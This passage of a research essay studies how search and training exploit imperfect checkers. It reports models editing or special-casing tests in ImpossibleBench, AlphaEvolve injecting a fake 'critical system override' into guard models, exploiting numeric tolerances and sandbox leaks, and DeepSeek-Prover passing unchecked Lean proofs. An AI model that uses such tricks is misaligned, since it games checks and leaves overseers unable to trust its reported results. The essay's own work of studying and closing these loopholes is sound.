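where $r$ is the strategy's average reward and $\eta$ is the learning rate, after which both probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the loophole earns 1 on every task, while honest work earns 0.4 on average because it succeeds on 40 percent of them. With a learning rate of 0.1, the odds of the loophole against honest work grow by a factor of $e^{0.1\times(1-0.4)}=e^{0.06}$ per step. That is only 6 percent, but over 100 steps it comes to $e^{6}$, or about 400-fold. A model that used the loophole once in 1,000 attempts at the start would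 use it in 29 percent of attempts after 100 steps and in 99 percent after 200.

This example makes several assumptions:

- The loophole works on every task and nobody catches it.
- Honest work never improves.
- The model sometimes tries the loophole at the start, because a probability of zero stays at zero.
- Each update uses average rewards, without the luck of individual attempts.
- The two strategies don't otherwise affect each other, although in a neural network they share the same weights.

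Improving honest work slows the takeover but does not reverse it. If honest work earned 0.9, the odds would still grow by 1 percent a step. Catching the loophole can reverse the takeover. If the developers detect the loophole 60 percent of the time and then give no reward, it earns 0.4 on average and loses its advantage. But if the tasks are so hard that honest work earns only 0.05, they have to detect the loophole 95 percent of the time to remove its advantage. Hard tasks therefore favour loopholes both because fewer honest candidates pass and because training has less honest success to reinforce.

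Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. They usually measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows in one of its proofs that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential of that output's reward, which is the same form as the update above. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy is the one the example reaches after 100 steps, when the loophole's odds are 400 times higher than at the start. The penalty stops the odds from growing further, but it applies to loopholes and discoveries in the same way.

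### Scores without a pass mark

Many checkers give a score instead of a verdict. Goodhart's law describes the corresponding problem for them: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Write the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the candidate's true value and $X$ is the checker's error. Selecting for a high $U$ selects for both a high $V$ and a high $X$, so the best-scoring candidate is usually worse than its score suggests. Whether a longer search returns discoveries or loopholes depends on how much of the selection goes into $V$.

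Whether a longer search returns loopholes or discoveries depends on how common extreme errors are. Suppose first that the true value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate can score above 10 if both $V$ and $X$ exceed 5, which has a probability of about $8\times10^{-14}$. An error above 10 on its own is far less likely, at about $8\times10^{-24}$. High scores therefore tend to come from both parts together, and a candidate that scores exactly 10 has a true value of 5 on average. A longer search still finds better candidates in this case, although on average error accounts for half of their scores.

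Now suppose the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, an error above 10 occurs in one of every 1,000 candidates, while the chance that $V$ and $X$ both exceed 5 is about 2 in a billion. Nearly every candidate with a score above 10 therefore has a huge error and an unremarkable true value.

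Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of both results. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, selecting for ever higher scores keeps raising the true value. If the error is independent but heavy-tailed, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the true value falls back towards its average without selection, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

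A KL penalty may not help with heavy-tailed error. A policy can behave as before except that one in every $t$ outputs scores around $t$. This raises the average score by about 1 however large $t$ is. The KL divergence from the original policy shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, because extreme scores were not so rare to begin with. The policy can therefore look almost unchanged while its average score is arbitrarily high, without being any more useful. Kwa and colleagues show only that such policies exist. They think ordinary training with a fixed penalty weight is more likely to move well away from the original behaviour than to find one of them.

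They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are networks that learn to predict how people would rate a text. Scores of randomly chosen and model-written texts looked mostly light-tailed, and a directed search for texts with extreme scores found none high enough to cause the catastrophe. These results are somewhat hard to reconcile with a 2022 finding by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that too much optimisation against a small reward model makes the results worse by the true standard. That should not happen if the errors are independent and light-tailed.

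Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of true value, because the features that a reward model overrates may be ones that people dislike. Strong selection can then fail even when the errors are light-tailed. In one of their examples, light-tailed errors average zero at every level of true value but occur only among mediocre candidates. Strong selection returns mediocre candidates, because only they can score far above their true value.

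A checker that only passes or fails candidates can't have heavy-tailed error, since its score never exceeds 1. But the search on the hard problem above returned 99.9 percent loopholes. The reassuring theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires that there are always better candidates to find, and a hard problem has very few.

### Tasks with no honest solution

If honest success is impossible, the share formula predicts that everything that passes is a loophole. This is true by definition, but how often language models pass such tasks has to be measured. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures it with programming tasks whose tests have been changed to contradict their written descriptions. In the one-off version, a single test requires a wrong value. In the conflicting version, an added test contradicts an existing one, so that a function would have to return,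 for example, both 4 and 5 for the same input. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in large software projects.

The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The instructions told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others special-cased the test inputs or made a function count its calls so that it could return different outputs for the same input. When a test required one value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any text.

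The SWE-bench rates need a correction. When *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark, it left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the changes had broken the test files, for instance by stopping them from compiling. GPT-5's rate on the remaining tasks would still be high, somewhere between 72 and 90 percent for the one-off version and between 43 and 67 percent for the conflicting one, depending on how many of the excluded tasks it had passed.

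ImpossibleBench also tests the effect of a longer search. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent. This increase is much smaller than the formula implies. If each submission were an independent draw with a 33 percent chance of passing, at least one of ten submissions would pass 98 percent of the time. Models can run the tests themselves before submitting, so a single submission already includes many tries. It also seems that a given model tends either to cheat on a given task or not to, and that allowing more submissions changes little.

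The wording of the instructions made a much larger difference. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a loose prompt and 1 percent with the strictest. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving the models a way to flag the problem and quit reduced GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These changes left the loopholes just as available. In a random search, $h$ depends only on the checker and how candidates are drawn, but with a language model it also depends on what the model treats as allowed.

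Zhong and colleagues also tried language models as a second checker. Given transcripts of successful cheating, these monitors caught 86 to 89 percent on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. For SWE-bench, $q$ is therefore between 0.35 and 0.58, and more than 99 percent of the results in the hard case above would still be loopholes. One monitor accepted a model's explanation that it was preserving "backward compatibility", even though the task was to stop using the old names.

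A study of about 80 open-weight models used P3-format Python puzzles. Each puzzle is a checking function, and the model must write a second function whose output makes the first return "true". The researchers collected ten answers from each model to each of 250 puzzles, a few of which turned out to be unsolvable. Most models hardly ever cheated, and 10 to 15 models accounted for nearly all the cheating. In every family the researchers compared, the reasoning version, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, cheated 2 to 23 times as often as the ordinary version.

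One puzzle asked for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning positive whole numbers with $a^n+b^n=c^n$ and $n$ greater than 2. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that none exist, so $g$ was zero. Phi-4-reasoning-plus tried several exponents, recalled the theorem, and then defined objects with their own false rules for powers, addition and equality, so that the equation came out true. In another puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 had to find at least 5 million paths through a network that had only 1,024. It enlarged the network to one with over 8 million paths and then solved that version legitimately. In both cases the model first searched for a solution and turned to a loophole when the search failed. This is about as much support as a single transcript can give the claim of process.

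The researchers report that no model ever answered that a puzzle had no solution, but they had prompted the models to reply only in code, which made that answer awkward to give. Their cheating detector was right on all 96 labelled examples they scored it on, but they had refined it on hand-labelled examples, so it may do less well on new tricks. Only a small fraction of the puzzles were unsolvable, so we can infer little about impossible tasks from the overall rates.

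Newer models seem to cheat less on impossible tasks, though the evidence is patchy. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's published safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked 37.5 percent of the time on impossible coding problems, or 20 percent with a prompt against hacking. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45 and 37.5 percent. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave seven conflicting SWE-bench tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without a message about permission or other agents, none of them edited a protected test in 46 runs. When a forged message claimed the edit was authorised, Sol made it in two of seven runs with a full set of tools. Zhang counted only edits to the tests, so the count would have missed models that special-cased the test inputs, which is how OpenAI's models mostly cheated on the one-off tasks in ImpossibleBench.

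It is less clear whether models cheat more when honest success becomes harder but remains possible. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid an answer file and a bug in the environments of three puzzle games, then made the games harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most models and games, cheating rose with each step. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) similarly finds that more of its eight models tend to attempt cheating on harder tasks.

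Two results show that models don't always cheat when they can't succeed honestly. Most models in the P3 study hardly ever cheated, although even the best one solved the puzzles honestly in only 63.5 percent of its attempts. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, and they suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated project before it can cheat in it. Neither result contradicts the share formula, which gives the proportion of loopholes among the answers that pass, not how many pass.

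In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories without any cheating in them to find a signal in models' internal activity that seems to track a task going badly. In three open models working on impossible or difficult coding tasks, this signal rose over the turns before a hack. Reducing it moderately made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, so the signal was probably part of the cause in that model. Reducing it further made the model read failing tests as passing. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure, so it can't explain why that model sometimes cheated and sometimes failed honestly.

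## What has evolutionary search found when its checker was imperfect?

In an evolutionary search, the checker is usually a short piece of code, and researchers can inspect both the code and whatever scored well under it. They can therefore see fairly easily whether one search yields both discoveries and loopholes, as it should if the claim of process is true. The best-known early case is Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built at Stanford around 1980.

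Eurisko worked with rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". Each rule had a numerical worth, which rose when the rule led to something useful, and Eurisko could also write new rules. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of the game Traveller, in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on warships. Eurisko's simulated battles favoured a swarm of small, slow, heavily armoured ships, which looked nothing like the other entries, and Lenat won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and Lenat won again with a new design. He stopped entering after they said they would otherwise end the tournament. (Lenat had sifted Eurisko's ideas by hand, and put his own share of the credit for the first win at about 60 percent.)

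One of the rules Eurisko had written reached nearly the highest possible worth. Lenat eventually found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko's rules could alter any of its code, including any safeguard, so Lenat moved part of the program into a layer they could not change.

The credit-taking rule clearly exploited a loophole. It was also tampering, because it altered the records Eurisko used to calculate worth. The fleets are harder to classify. They were legal, and Traveller's rulebook defines winning about as completely as the rules of Go do, but the organisers evidently wanted a different kind of contest.

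*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the collection that includes GenProg's empty list, describes a search that produced discoveries instead of loopholes after its designer changed the checker. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. Sims then let each creature settle on the ground before timing it, and the same kind of search produced creatures that moved under their own power.

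Another story in the collection describes a valid solution that looks like a loophole. Researchers wanted a six-legged robot to have a gait for every amount of contact between its feet and the ground, and they expected no solution for zero contact. The search found one in which the robot walked on its elbows. Like the examples Krakovna and colleagues collected, these stories are weak evidence of how often searches find loopholes or unexpected valid solutions.

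### Turning a conjecture into a score

A conjecture is true or false, but an evolutionary search needs to know which of two failed candidates came closer. Many conjectures can supply this because they state an inequality. In 2021 the mathematician Adam Zsolt Wagner used a conjecture about graphs, which are sets of points called vertices with some pairs joined by edges. It involves two numbers. One is the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the table that records which vertices are joined. The other is the matching number $\mu$, the largest number of edges that can be chosen so that no two share a vertex. The conjecture was that every connected graph with $n\ge 3$ vertices satisfies

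$$\lambda+\mu \;\ge\; \sqrt{n-1}+1.$$

Wagner's program gave better scores to graphs with smaller $\lambda+\mu$. A neural network generated 19-vertex graphs by including or omitting each of the 171 possible edges, one at a time. After each round, the program trained the network to imitate the best graphs so far. This is reinforcement learning, but it uses the same loop as evolutionary search.

The program found a counterexample. One graph that violates the conjecture has two hubs with eight leaves each, both joined to one other vertex. Every edge touches a hub, so $\mu=2$, and a short calculation gives $\lambda=\sqrt{10}$. The sum is about 5.16, but the conjecture requires at least $\sqrt{18}+1$, or about 5.24. The checker was imperfect because it calculated $\lambda$ with rounded numbers, but a gap of 0.08 is far too large to be a rounding error.

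Two later systems changed what the search varies. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, evolves short programs that build the mathematical object. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, where the goal is to find large sets of points with no three in a line. PatternBoost alternates between making small changes to improve objects and training a neural network on the best of them, and it disproved a 30-year-old conjecture.

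### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, evolves whole files of code, using a language model to write the variants. The user supplies a few simple starting programs and an evaluator that runs each program and scores the result.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) describes trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. For most of these, the team used a "search mode", in which each evolving program searches for a good object instead of building one directly. The program starts from the best object found so far and has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find a better one. Its score is the score of the best object it finds. A call to a language model is slow and expensive, but in this mode a single call can lead to millions of quick trials, each of which is another chance to hit a flaw in the evaluator.

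Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known answer on 23 of the 67 problems and matched it on 36, which leaves eight where it fell short. The number of improvements is a little hard to interpret because the list included solved problems, where a match is the best possible outcome.

Some of the improvements broke records that people had tried to beat. In one problem, the goal is to choose as many points as possible from a 64 by 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. PatternBoost's developers had reached 110 points and suspected that 112 was possible, but had not found such a set in months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one after a few days, with advice from Georgiev and colleagues about the set's likely symmetry.

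AlphaEvolve was less successful with well-known conjectures. One, due to Paul Erdős and András Gyárfás, says that if every vertex of a finite graph has at least three edges, the graph contains a loop whose length is 4, 8, 16 or another power of two. This isn't an inequality, so the team made up a score that subtracted points for every such loop and every vertex with too few edges. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample among graphs with up to 40 vertices. It also found none to several other open conjectures, perhaps because they are true.

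Some unrequested results were welcome. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for two orders of a deck of cards that made the set of orders between them as complicated as possible by a certain measure. When the number of cards was a power of two, the program shrank to about five lines, and the mathematicians realised that it was building enormous higher-dimensional cubes. "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes," Jordan Ellenberg, a member of the group, told Quanta Magazine. Like loopholes, the cubes passed the checker for a reason the group had not foreseen, but the group was glad to learn it.

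### Flaws in the scoring code

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One of the two sources they mention is a condition that should hold everywhere but is tested only at certain points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function $-\sin^2(100\pi x)$ passes because it is zero at all of those points, even though it is negative everywhere else.

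Something similar happened with the first problem the team tried, which concerns how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. The score depends on integrals, which a computer estimates from a limited number of values. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a very irregular one that made the estimate inaccurate and the score impossibly high. Mathematicians had already proved that the true value can't exceed 0.411, so a higher score had to be an error. On a problem without a known limit, the same kind of error might have been mistaken for a record.

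For related problems, the team allowed only step functions, which are constant on each of many intervals of equal width. The overlap of two such functions changes linearly between shifts that are whole numbers of steps, so its highest and lowest values occur at those shifts or at the ends of the range, and a finite check is exact. With this restriction, AlphaEvolve improved the previous bounds on all the related problems. In one, it lowered the upper bound on a constant once conjectured to be $\pi/2$ (about 1.571) from 1.50992 to 1.5032. The team had also started using search mode and did not go back to the first problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction.

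The second source of cheating was the use of cheap language models inside the evaluator. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program gained 1,000 units for each function it identified, and lost 1 unit each time it looked up a value of the function and 10 each time it put a simple question to a language model that had the answer. Early programs asked whether the function was periodic or a polynomial. Later ones found phrasings that made the model reveal the formula, for instance by beginning its reply with "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic". The best programs were the ones that extracted the formula most quickly. The team then restricted the model to answering "yes" or "no". After that, AlphaEvolve's programs beat versions that could not ask questions, but the model often answered wrongly and the programs were not very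 reliable.

An evaluator can also be accurate but test too few cases. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles needed to cover an $n$ by $n$ grid while leaving one square uncovered in each row and column. The prompt asked for a method that works for every $n$, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all perfect squares, but one of its programs did well on some other sizes and badly on the rest. The tilings for perfect squares were a real success, but the program still exploited a loophole, because the evaluator didn't test the other sizes the prompt required.

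### Eight points that pass for a counterexample

Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it, though that distance can differ from vertex to vertex.

Computers usually store distances as rounded numbers, so the team's first evaluator counted distances as equal if they agreed to a high precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points in almost the same spot, which made their distances from any faraway point nearly identical.

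Eight points are enough to exploit a tolerance like this. Draw two circles of radius 1, each passing through the other's centre. On each circle, place four points close to the other circle's centre, with neighbours a small distance $\delta$ apart. Measured from the line through the two centres, their heights are $-\tfrac32\delta$, $-\tfrac12\delta$, $\tfrac12\delta$ and $\tfrac32\delta$. All eight points lie on the edge of the region where the two discs overlap, so they form a convex polygon. The distance from a point at height $a$ in one cluster to a point at height $b$ in the other is approximately

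$$1-ab.$$

The product $ab$ is at most $\tfrac94\delta^2$ in absolute value. If $\delta$ is a millionth, the four distances from any vertex to the opposite cluster differ from 1 by at most about two trillionths. An evaluator with a tolerance of one part in ten billion accepts this octagon as a counterexample. But the distances aren't exactly equal, and they become equal only in the limit as $\delta$ goes to 0, where the points merge and there is no octagon.

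The repaired evaluator scaled each polygon so that its greatest width was 1. For each vertex, it then found the four other vertices whose distances were most alike, measured how far those distances were from their average, and divided this error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. (The error formula in the paper gives 1 for four equal distances, so the calculation here uses the amount by which it exceeds 1.)

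The octagon shows why the error is divided by the square of the shortest side. Its largest error is about $\tfrac94\delta^2$ and its shortest side is about $\delta$. Dividing by the side alone would leave about $\tfrac94\delta$, which still goes to zero as the points in each cluster move closer together. Dividing by the square leaves about $\tfrac94$ for every small $\delta$, so moving the points closer no longer helps.

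With the original evaluator, AlphaEvolve had appeared to find the counterexample Erdős asked about. After the new score closed the loophole, it found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance from it, but none with four. Ludwig Danzer had already found a polygon with three, as had Peter Fishburn and James Reeds.

### Tolerances that do no harm

A checker can safely accept approximate answers if a theorem guarantees that an exact answer lies nearby. AlphaEvolve's best-known result of this sort concerns how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions the record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. Each arrangement was scored by the total overlap between its spheres. Rounding often keeps that total from reaching exactly zero, but once it was below about $10^{-20}$, the researchers could prove that a slight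 adjustment gave a correct arrangement. No such theorem covers the octagon, so its tiny errors don't show whether a true solution exists.

Another approach is to make sure that any error lowers the score. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can be moved around a right-angled corner in a corridor. An evaluator that checked only separate positions could miss a sofa passing through a wall as it moved from one to the next. For a three-dimensional version, Georgiev and colleagues divided the path into very small movements and counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. By this method, AlphaEvolve's best sofa has a volume of at least 1.81, and its actual volume is probably about 1.84. Even the lower figure exceeds the estimated volumes of the two earlier candidates, 1.74 and 1.77.

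In the notation of the share formula, a cautious score is designed to make $h$ zero, but it also lowers $g$. This is worthwhile if true successes beat the old record by more than the caution lowers their scores. When the possible gain is in the sixth decimal place, a cautious score may reject every candidate.

### Fixed mathematics and certified survivors

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, suggests treating the evaluation code as "immutable mathematics". AlphaEvolve may rewrite the search code, but changing the evaluator would change the problem being solved. Eurisko lacked this separation until Lenat added the protected layer.

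Code that can't change during a run can still be wrong, though. Bérczi did about ten runs on each of three problems, with runs lasting from a few hours to two days. Bérczi found that several shorter runs worked better than one long one because they gave more chances to close loopholes and improve the tests between runs.

One of Bérczi's safeguards uses symmetry. The vertices of a graph can be numbered in many ways, and a program might do well only because of a convenient numbering. Bérczi therefore scrambled each example several times and typically used the worst result, or something close to it, as the score. An average would let a program make up for failing on some numberings by doing well on others. Bérczi also gave credit for partial progress where full success was rare, and warns that without a carefully graded score the search tends either to stagnate or to exploit the evaluator. But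 partial credit can also be exploited, as the CoastRunners boat did with points for targets along the route.

A stricter remedy is to require a proof with every candidate. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) did this for spacecraft control tasks such as docking. Each candidate consists of a control rule and a certificate that the rule works. For docking, the certificate is a quantity a bit like energy, which must keep falling as the spacecraft approaches its target. If it always falls, the spacecraft can't drift away or circle forever. The search proposes both parts, and a checker tests the certificate in exact fractions, so there is no rounding to exploit. Only a certified candidate can be the final result.

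In one docking experiment, Jain and colleagues kept the objective and the method of making variants the same and changed only whether the search reserved places for certified candidates. Every run with reserved places found new certified designs, and no run without them did. Jain and colleagues then looked for certificates for the 9,399 controllers that the search without reserved places had produced, and found them for two. The others may still work well, because a good controller can lack a certificate of the chosen type.

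An exact certificate check can safely guide the search because it has no loopholes for the property it certifies, and in this experiment using it that way helped a lot. The earlier advice to keep a second checker out of the search until the end applies to checkers with loopholes that a search can exploit.

The certificate only covers what it states. Among the best controllers for a pursuit task, the ranking of the methods changed when Jain and colleagues replaced a crude approximation of how the spacecraft moves between time steps with a more accurate one. In a separate experiment, they let a language model run the whole search, and one such search read an archived answer that its sandbox had left accessible. The final controllers all had valid certificates, so this did not produce a bad controller. It did spoil the run as a measure of how well the model could search. (Lean proofs of the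 best designs came later, and whether proof assistants have loopholes of their own is the subject of the next section.)

### When only the highest score counts

Under the share formula, the proportion of loopholes among all candidates that pass does not depend on how long the search runs. But most evolutionary searches report only their best candidate. If a loophole scores higher than any legitimate answer, a search that finds it will report it, and a longer search is more likely to find it.

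In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) came across an example while comparing three evolutionary methods, EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve. All three used the same language model and evaluators. The researchers ran each method 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 rounds per run, whereas most studies use one to three runs.

One task was to schedule three workloads of 100 database transactions each so that the transactions all finish as early as possible. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice in a schedule, but not that every transaction appeared.

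| Method | Best score in 40 runs | Transactions scheduled, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 255 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 |

AdaEvolve's winning program scheduled one transaction from each workload and ignored the other 99. Its score was more than four times any earlier result. By the official scores EvoX came last, yet its best program was the only one of the three that did the whole job. (The paper doesn't give the best complete schedules from the other two methods, so EvoX may not have been the best scheduler.)

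Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with this trick. If each run has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it, a study with one run would report it 5 percent of the time, a study with three runs 14 percent, and a study with 40 runs 87 percent. The chance that the published result uses the loophole therefore rises with the number of runs.

Oved and colleagues see this as an argument for more runs, because a small study would probably have missed the flaw in the benchmark. That is reasonable if someone reads the winning program, but extra runs make the result worse if people look only at the leaderboard. The researchers kept the flawed scores in their comparison to match earlier work, and they say so.

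The number of runs also changed the ranking of methods on a task where nobody reported cheating. The task was to plan data transfers between cloud servers, and EvoX was the worst method with one run and the best with 40. A claimed improvement can therefore disappear on re-evaluation because of luck or an unequal budget, even if the search exploited no loophole.

### Both kinds of find in one run

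Most of these cases fall slightly short of supporting the claim of process. AlphaEvolve produced its false polygons and its new point sets on different problems. AdaEvolve's two exploiting runs had the same settings as the other 38, but they were separate runs. The best evidence from a single run comes from a logic puzzle that Georgiev and colleagues invented as a side experiment.

Three guards stand in front of three doors, which hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only when asked about the prize behind Door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions and then opens a door. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that chose the questions, and three cheap language models played the guards. The score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average.

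AlphaEvolve soon found a perfect strategy, which uses questions of the form "If I asked you whether the $110 is behind Door A, would you say yes?" A liar would lie about his own lie, so both liars and truth-tellers give a true answer. The strategy should have earned $110 every time, but it earned $83 because the wording led the cheap models to make mistakes.

The search first tried clearer phrasings of the same question, which raised the average to $94. Then the language model that wrote the variants proposed in its notes to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". The next programs told the guards that there had been a system error and they must temporarily answer truthfully, which earned $103. A longer message announcing a "critical system override" earned the full $110.

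In a single run, with the same model and evaluator, the search found a correct solution to the puzzle and then a loophole, which won because the evaluator had undervalued the correct solution. If the guards had interpreted the question correctly, the honest strategy would have earned the maximum score, and no manipulation could have beaten it. A checker can therefore push a search towards loopholes by marking down good candidates, as well as by the more familiar fault of accepting bad ones.

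This supports the claim about process, at least for the search loop. The selection step handles an honest question and a fake system message the same way, and the search needed no new component to move from one to the other. Sims's creatures and the polygons also support the claim, since in both cases changing the score was enough to change what the search returned. These cases don't show how often a search exploits its checker. Georgiev and colleagues do not say how many of their runs did so, and nobody seems to have run one search against a series of gradually worse checkers and counted both kinds of find.

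The evidence is weaker for the part of the system that proposes candidates. Unlike GenProg, the model inside AlphaEvolve wrote that it was going to stop playing by the rules of the puzzle, so its text, at least, distinguished proposals that followed the rules from proposals that broke them. If the model can tell them apart, an instruction might suppress only the rule-breaking proposals, as the stricter prompts did for GPT-5 in ImpossibleBench. Rerunning the puzzle with an instruction to respect the guards' roles would be an easy way to test this, provided that the search could still find the truth-forcing question.

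## Does a proof assistant remove the loopholes?

Each of AlphaEvolve's evaluators was a scoring program written for a single problem, and each could contain its own mistakes. A proof assistant works for almost any theorem, because it checks a proof down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Most mathematicians who use a proof assistant use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts nearly 300,000 theorems in Lean's library, Mathlib.

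Until recently, people had to translate proofs into this form by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Nobody is going to read a proof that long, so anyone who relies on it is relying on the checker.

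### From source text to a checked proof

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement. If that statement differs in meaning from the informal one, even a correct proof of it exploits a loophole. The next section covers such cases.

Humans and AIs write proofs in a shorthand of commands such as "simplify this" or "try every case". A part of Lean called the elaborator runs the commands and fills in the logical steps to produce a complete proof, known as a proof term. Users can reprogram the elaborator, which lets mathematicians add their own notation and automation. A Lean file can therefore also run any code while Lean processes it, and can even change what the word "theorem" does. This gives a search many ways to exploit the elaborator, so Lean's design doesn't assume that the elaborator's output is correct. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, calls the elaborator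 "untrusted by design".

In Lean, a statement is a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof is an object, or term, of that type. The kernel is the small program that checks the finished term. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If a term applies this function to something that isn't a proof of A, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the term. The kernel applies the same check whether the term came from a mathematician, a language model or a malicious program. A search can exploit the kernel only if the kernel has a bug.

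Some proofs also need a long calculation, which the kernel can do only slowly, by applying its rules one at a time. A command called `native_decide` instead has Lean compile the calculation, run it directly on the processor and trust the answer, which can be several orders of magnitude faster. In the forum thread *Automated verification of native_decide*, started by GasStationManager (2025), the mathematician Yaël Dillies explains the command as "Trust all the non-Lean implementations of the Lean functions I use". That includes the whole compiler and any fast replacement code that users supply, and people know several ways to prove false statements with the command. Its use is easy to detect, though, because another command lists the assumptions behind a theorem, including any use of `native_decide`, and Mathlib doesn't allow proofs that rely on it.

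AI provers use `native_decide` fairly often, mostly for harmless things. GasStationManager, a pseudonymous forum user, found it in 11 of the competition solutions published for a model called Kimina-Prover. One of these used it only to count the members of a small set. GasStationManager also had Claude try to replace such steps with ordinary proofs in a few published solutions, and Claude eventually succeeded every time.

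Even a bug in code with no obvious connection to logic can create a loophole. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display a few nonsensical lines as a checked proof of the theorem. The flaw was outside the kernel, in a low-level function that extracts parts of text strings, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

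### A skill that was a flaw

In spring 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, with a reward when Lean accepted a proof. DeepSeek was surprised to find that a small version of the model had solved 13 university competition problems that a version almost a hundred times larger had not, often by using an unusual technique for handling the sizes of finite sets. Its paper presented this as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

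Lean users who examined the model's proofs found that it was exploiting a flaw in Lean. By 10 May they were discussing what to do about it in *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025). One of the accepted proofs contained `apply?`, a command that makes Lean suggest results that might help but proves nothing itself, so Lean should have reported the proof as incomplete. But as Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, explained in the thread, a theorem that Lean silently deletes never reaches the kernel, which then finds no errors because it has nothing to check. In Rute's view, DeepSeek had trusted the front end too much, and the standard tool for rechecking proofs could not yet check whether the expected theorem was still there.

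The theorem in that proof was true: if $n$ non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least $n$. A reviewer who tested it on examples would therefore have found nothing wrong. The step that `apply?` was supposed to fill was meant to be the standard inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but the model had written it wrongly. Thomas Zhu, another user in the thread, noticed that the exponent $1/m$ used whole-number division, which gives 0 whenever $m$ is 2 or more. With an exponent of 0, the step means that the average of any $m$ non-negative numbers is at least 1, which is false if they are all zero. The model had not proved the theorem, as the task required.

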